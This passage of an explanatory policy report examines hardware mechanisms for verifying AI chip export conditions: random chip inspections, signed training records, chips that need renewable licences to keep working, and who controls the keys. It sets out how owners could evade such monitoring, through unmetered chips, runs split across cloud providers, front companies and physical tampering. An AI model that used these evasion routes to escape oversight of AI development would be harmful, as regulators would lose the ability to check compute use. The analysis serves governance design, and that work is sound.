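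Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would need to examine. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly trains a model the size of Google's PaLM, which took 2.56 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. To finish in 30 days it needs about 990 chips at full speed, or 0.99 percent of the total. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95 percent of those will have saved at least one. A chip picked at random therefore has about a 0.94 percent chance of holding evidence. With 245 picks, the chance of finding at least one such chip is

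1 − (1 − 0.0094)<sup>245</sup> ≈ 0.90

Repeating this every month would take about 3,000 inspections a year. For a run fifty times as large, 60 a year would be enough, because the company would have to use far more of its chips.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs above roughly 10<sup>25</sup> operations across ten million chips worldwide, if each examined 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. BIS had 11 export control officers in 2024. The staffing looks manageable by the standards of nuclear inspection, but the calculation assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips and can reach any chip they pick from it, and BIS has neither the list nor that access.

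*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a working version of part of the method, built for a different purpose: letting scientists check each other's claims about training. The system records a fingerprint of the model at every update, links the signed records so that nobody can quietly remove one, and repeats a random sample of updates. In the largest test, on a model with 2.02 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns), training took at most 19 percent longer and needed at most 11 percent more memory. The model was small by current standards, but most of the hardware proposals lack any such measurements.

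Repeating randomly chosen updates is good at catching long deceptions. If the system repeats one update in a hundred and a developer falsifies 1,000 updates, it will almost certainly repeat at least one false update. If the developer falsifies only ten, the chance of repeating any of them is about 10 percent.

The system also assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter the recording program, which runs on the developer's own computers. That assumption may be good enough for researchers competing on a leaderboard, but it would be risky to make about a government laboratory. A cryptographic proof could remove the need for it, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) identifies cost as the main obstacle. Liu and Sharma consider existing proofs too slow for training even much smaller models.

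### Chips that need permission to keep working

Counters and training records provide evidence, but they do not stop anyone from breaking a condition. A chip could enforce a condition itself if it needed a renewable licence, meaning a signed message that lets it work for a fixed time or a fixed number of operations. The chip would check the signature with a key in its hardware, count down its allowance, and stop or slow down when the allowance ran out.

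The owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block an order to switch off. Petrie and colleagues therefore argue that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires unless renewed. The unlock codes for Japanese machine tools work similarly, since the machine stays off until the maker acts.

An H200 running at half its peak speed does about 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a month. If its licence allowed that many, smugglers could use the chip in Shenzhen for a few weeks before needing a new licence. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1 percent of its normal performance. At that speed, a 90-day training run would take nearly 25 years.

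The licensing authority would still need a reason to refuse renewal. If the licence restricts where a chip may be used, the authority could require a new location test before each renewal. It could also require an auditor's report confirming that the chip's recent work had kept to the agreed terms.

Ansari judges that hardware off-switches need years of research. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, which shows that chips can be made to restrict their own functions when customers have little reason to fight the restriction. Shavit cites a closer precedent, the firmware limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia put on some graphics cards in 2021, but it did not last.

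### Tested against real conditions

No current AI chip licence limits the size of a training run, but such a limit would suit these methods well. The other conditions in the table resemble ones that BIS already imposes. The middle column assumes that researchers get the proposed hardware to work.

| Condition | What the chips could attest | What officials would still need |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above a given size | The total number of operations behind a model | Evidence that no unmetered chips contributed |
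| No military end use | Which program ran, on which data | Contracts, ownership records, intelligence |
| No undisclosed remote customers | Which account started each job | Checks on who controls the account |
| No passing on trained models | That the model went only to named chips, encrypted so that others cannot read it | The identity of the people using those chips |
| No resale | The chip's identity and rough location | Company records or a visit |

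The condition on military use is hard to verify from the chip because the same computation can serve different purposes. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for security flaws in a computer system. The chips would do the same work whether the user wanted to repair the flaws or exploit them. An inspector who knew the user's identity and customers could often tell which, but that information is not in the chip.

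Avellar suggests that officials compare a buyer's stated use with its line of business. Unusually heavy computing by a biology laboratory, for instance, might deserve a question. Avellar rates this check as weak on its own, because a front company can choose a business that would explain its demand for chips. Some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may also need too little computing to stand out.

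Chips also cannot prove who is behind a remote customer. Suppose a Chinese military institute sets up a company in Singapore and rents chips in Malaysia through it. The chips could sign an accurate record of the company's account, its programs and every operation, but the record would not show who owns the company, which is what matters under BIS's November rule on remote access.

Adding up the work of many chips is easier if all of them issue receipts. If the developer also uses some older chips that don't, the metered chips receive the older chips' results as ordinary data. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge this gap and think researchers can probably close it. A developer could also train several smaller models, each under the limit, and combine them into one system.

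Dividing a run among several cloud companies would hide its total size and could also defeat BIS's threshold for remote access. Dividing the work slows it down, but Ansari cites companies that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Avellar proposes that cloud providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that a developer might also do its forbidden research on a secret group of chips and use monitored ones only for the final large run. It suggests that inspectors review the code and data of that run as well as its size.

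Researchers on AI treaties have mostly planned to use several kinds of evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for preventing violations at monitored sites. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include checks built into the chips, and four include cryptographic proof of training.

### When the owner attacks the chip

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken attestation. This matters more for export control than for cloud computing, where the chip's owner is usually a company with a reputation to protect. An exported chip may belong to the party that officials suspect. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering.

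Shavit replies that tampering need not be impossible if inspectors can detect it afterwards. Most physical attacks damage the chip, and special packaging would make the damage harder to hide. Inspectors could check for this damage during the random inspections that look for evidence of training, and an owner that did not want them in its data centre could send the selected chips to a neutral site. Ansari likewise takes the IAEA as a model, because its seals are meant to reveal interference rather than withstand it.

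Supporters also argue from cost. rebuilding.tech proposes looser export limits for chips with approved security features, provided that the total cost of defeating those features rises with the number of chips. If defeating the protection takes $5,000 of skilled work per chip, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to spend $50 million. If the smuggler could instead spend $50 million once on a method that worked on every chip, using it on 100,000 chips would cost only $500 each.

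Ansari thinks existing protections, if properly designed, could be enough against most companies that merely want to avoid paperwork. A government with its own laboratories could probably defeat them on individual chips, but doing so on thousands would be impractical. The greater danger from a government is a weakness planted during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run.

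These replies are fairly convincing for chips in countries that allow inspections, but much less so for chips in China, which controls when American officials may visit and has the laboratories and the motive to tamper with them. The rebuilding.tech proposal advises against using such features to justify exports to China or Russia.

### Who holds the keys

Nvidia signs its chips' firmware, certifies their keys and publishes the golden measurements. Intel's separate service verifies Intel's own processors but still uses Nvidia's service to verify the AI chip. If BIS relied on attestation reports, it would face the conflict of interest that CSET wanted to avoid in location tests. Foreign buyers would still fear hidden functions, a concern China raised over the H20.

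Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the guarantee processor's design so that anyone can examine it, and having experts take apart sample chips to check that they match it. Updates could also require approval from several governments. That might reassure countries negotiating a treaty, but BIS has little reason to share control over a licence condition with the buyer's government.

Confidentiality limits what any of these systems can check. Training data, methods and finished models are trade secrets, and a full transcript contains all three. Shavit suggested that both sides could agree on a neutral group of computers to repeat the sampled steps, so that inspectors would learn only whether the transcript was genuine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also relies on a data centre that both sides trust. A signed total reveals much less than a transcript,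 but it gives an inspector less to examine. Someone will probably have to look at a program to tell whether it has a military purpose.

Whoever can withhold a renewable licence could also use that power for aims unrelated to the original condition. A government could use it to win a trade dispute, much as the White House had SpaceX restrict Ukraine's Starlink service in October 2026. A failure of the licensing service could do similar harm, since thousands of honest owners might lose the use of their chips.

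One safeguard would let every chip keep doing certain harmless work without a licence, such as running in a small group or using an approved model. Petrie and colleagues compare this to a bill of rights for owners. But if the issuing government could not change those permissions later, it could not reliably close a loophole in them. Another option is to give the chip no off-switch and use it only to produce evidence. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give governments no new power to coerce owners, though a buyer could then break a condition and keep using its chips.
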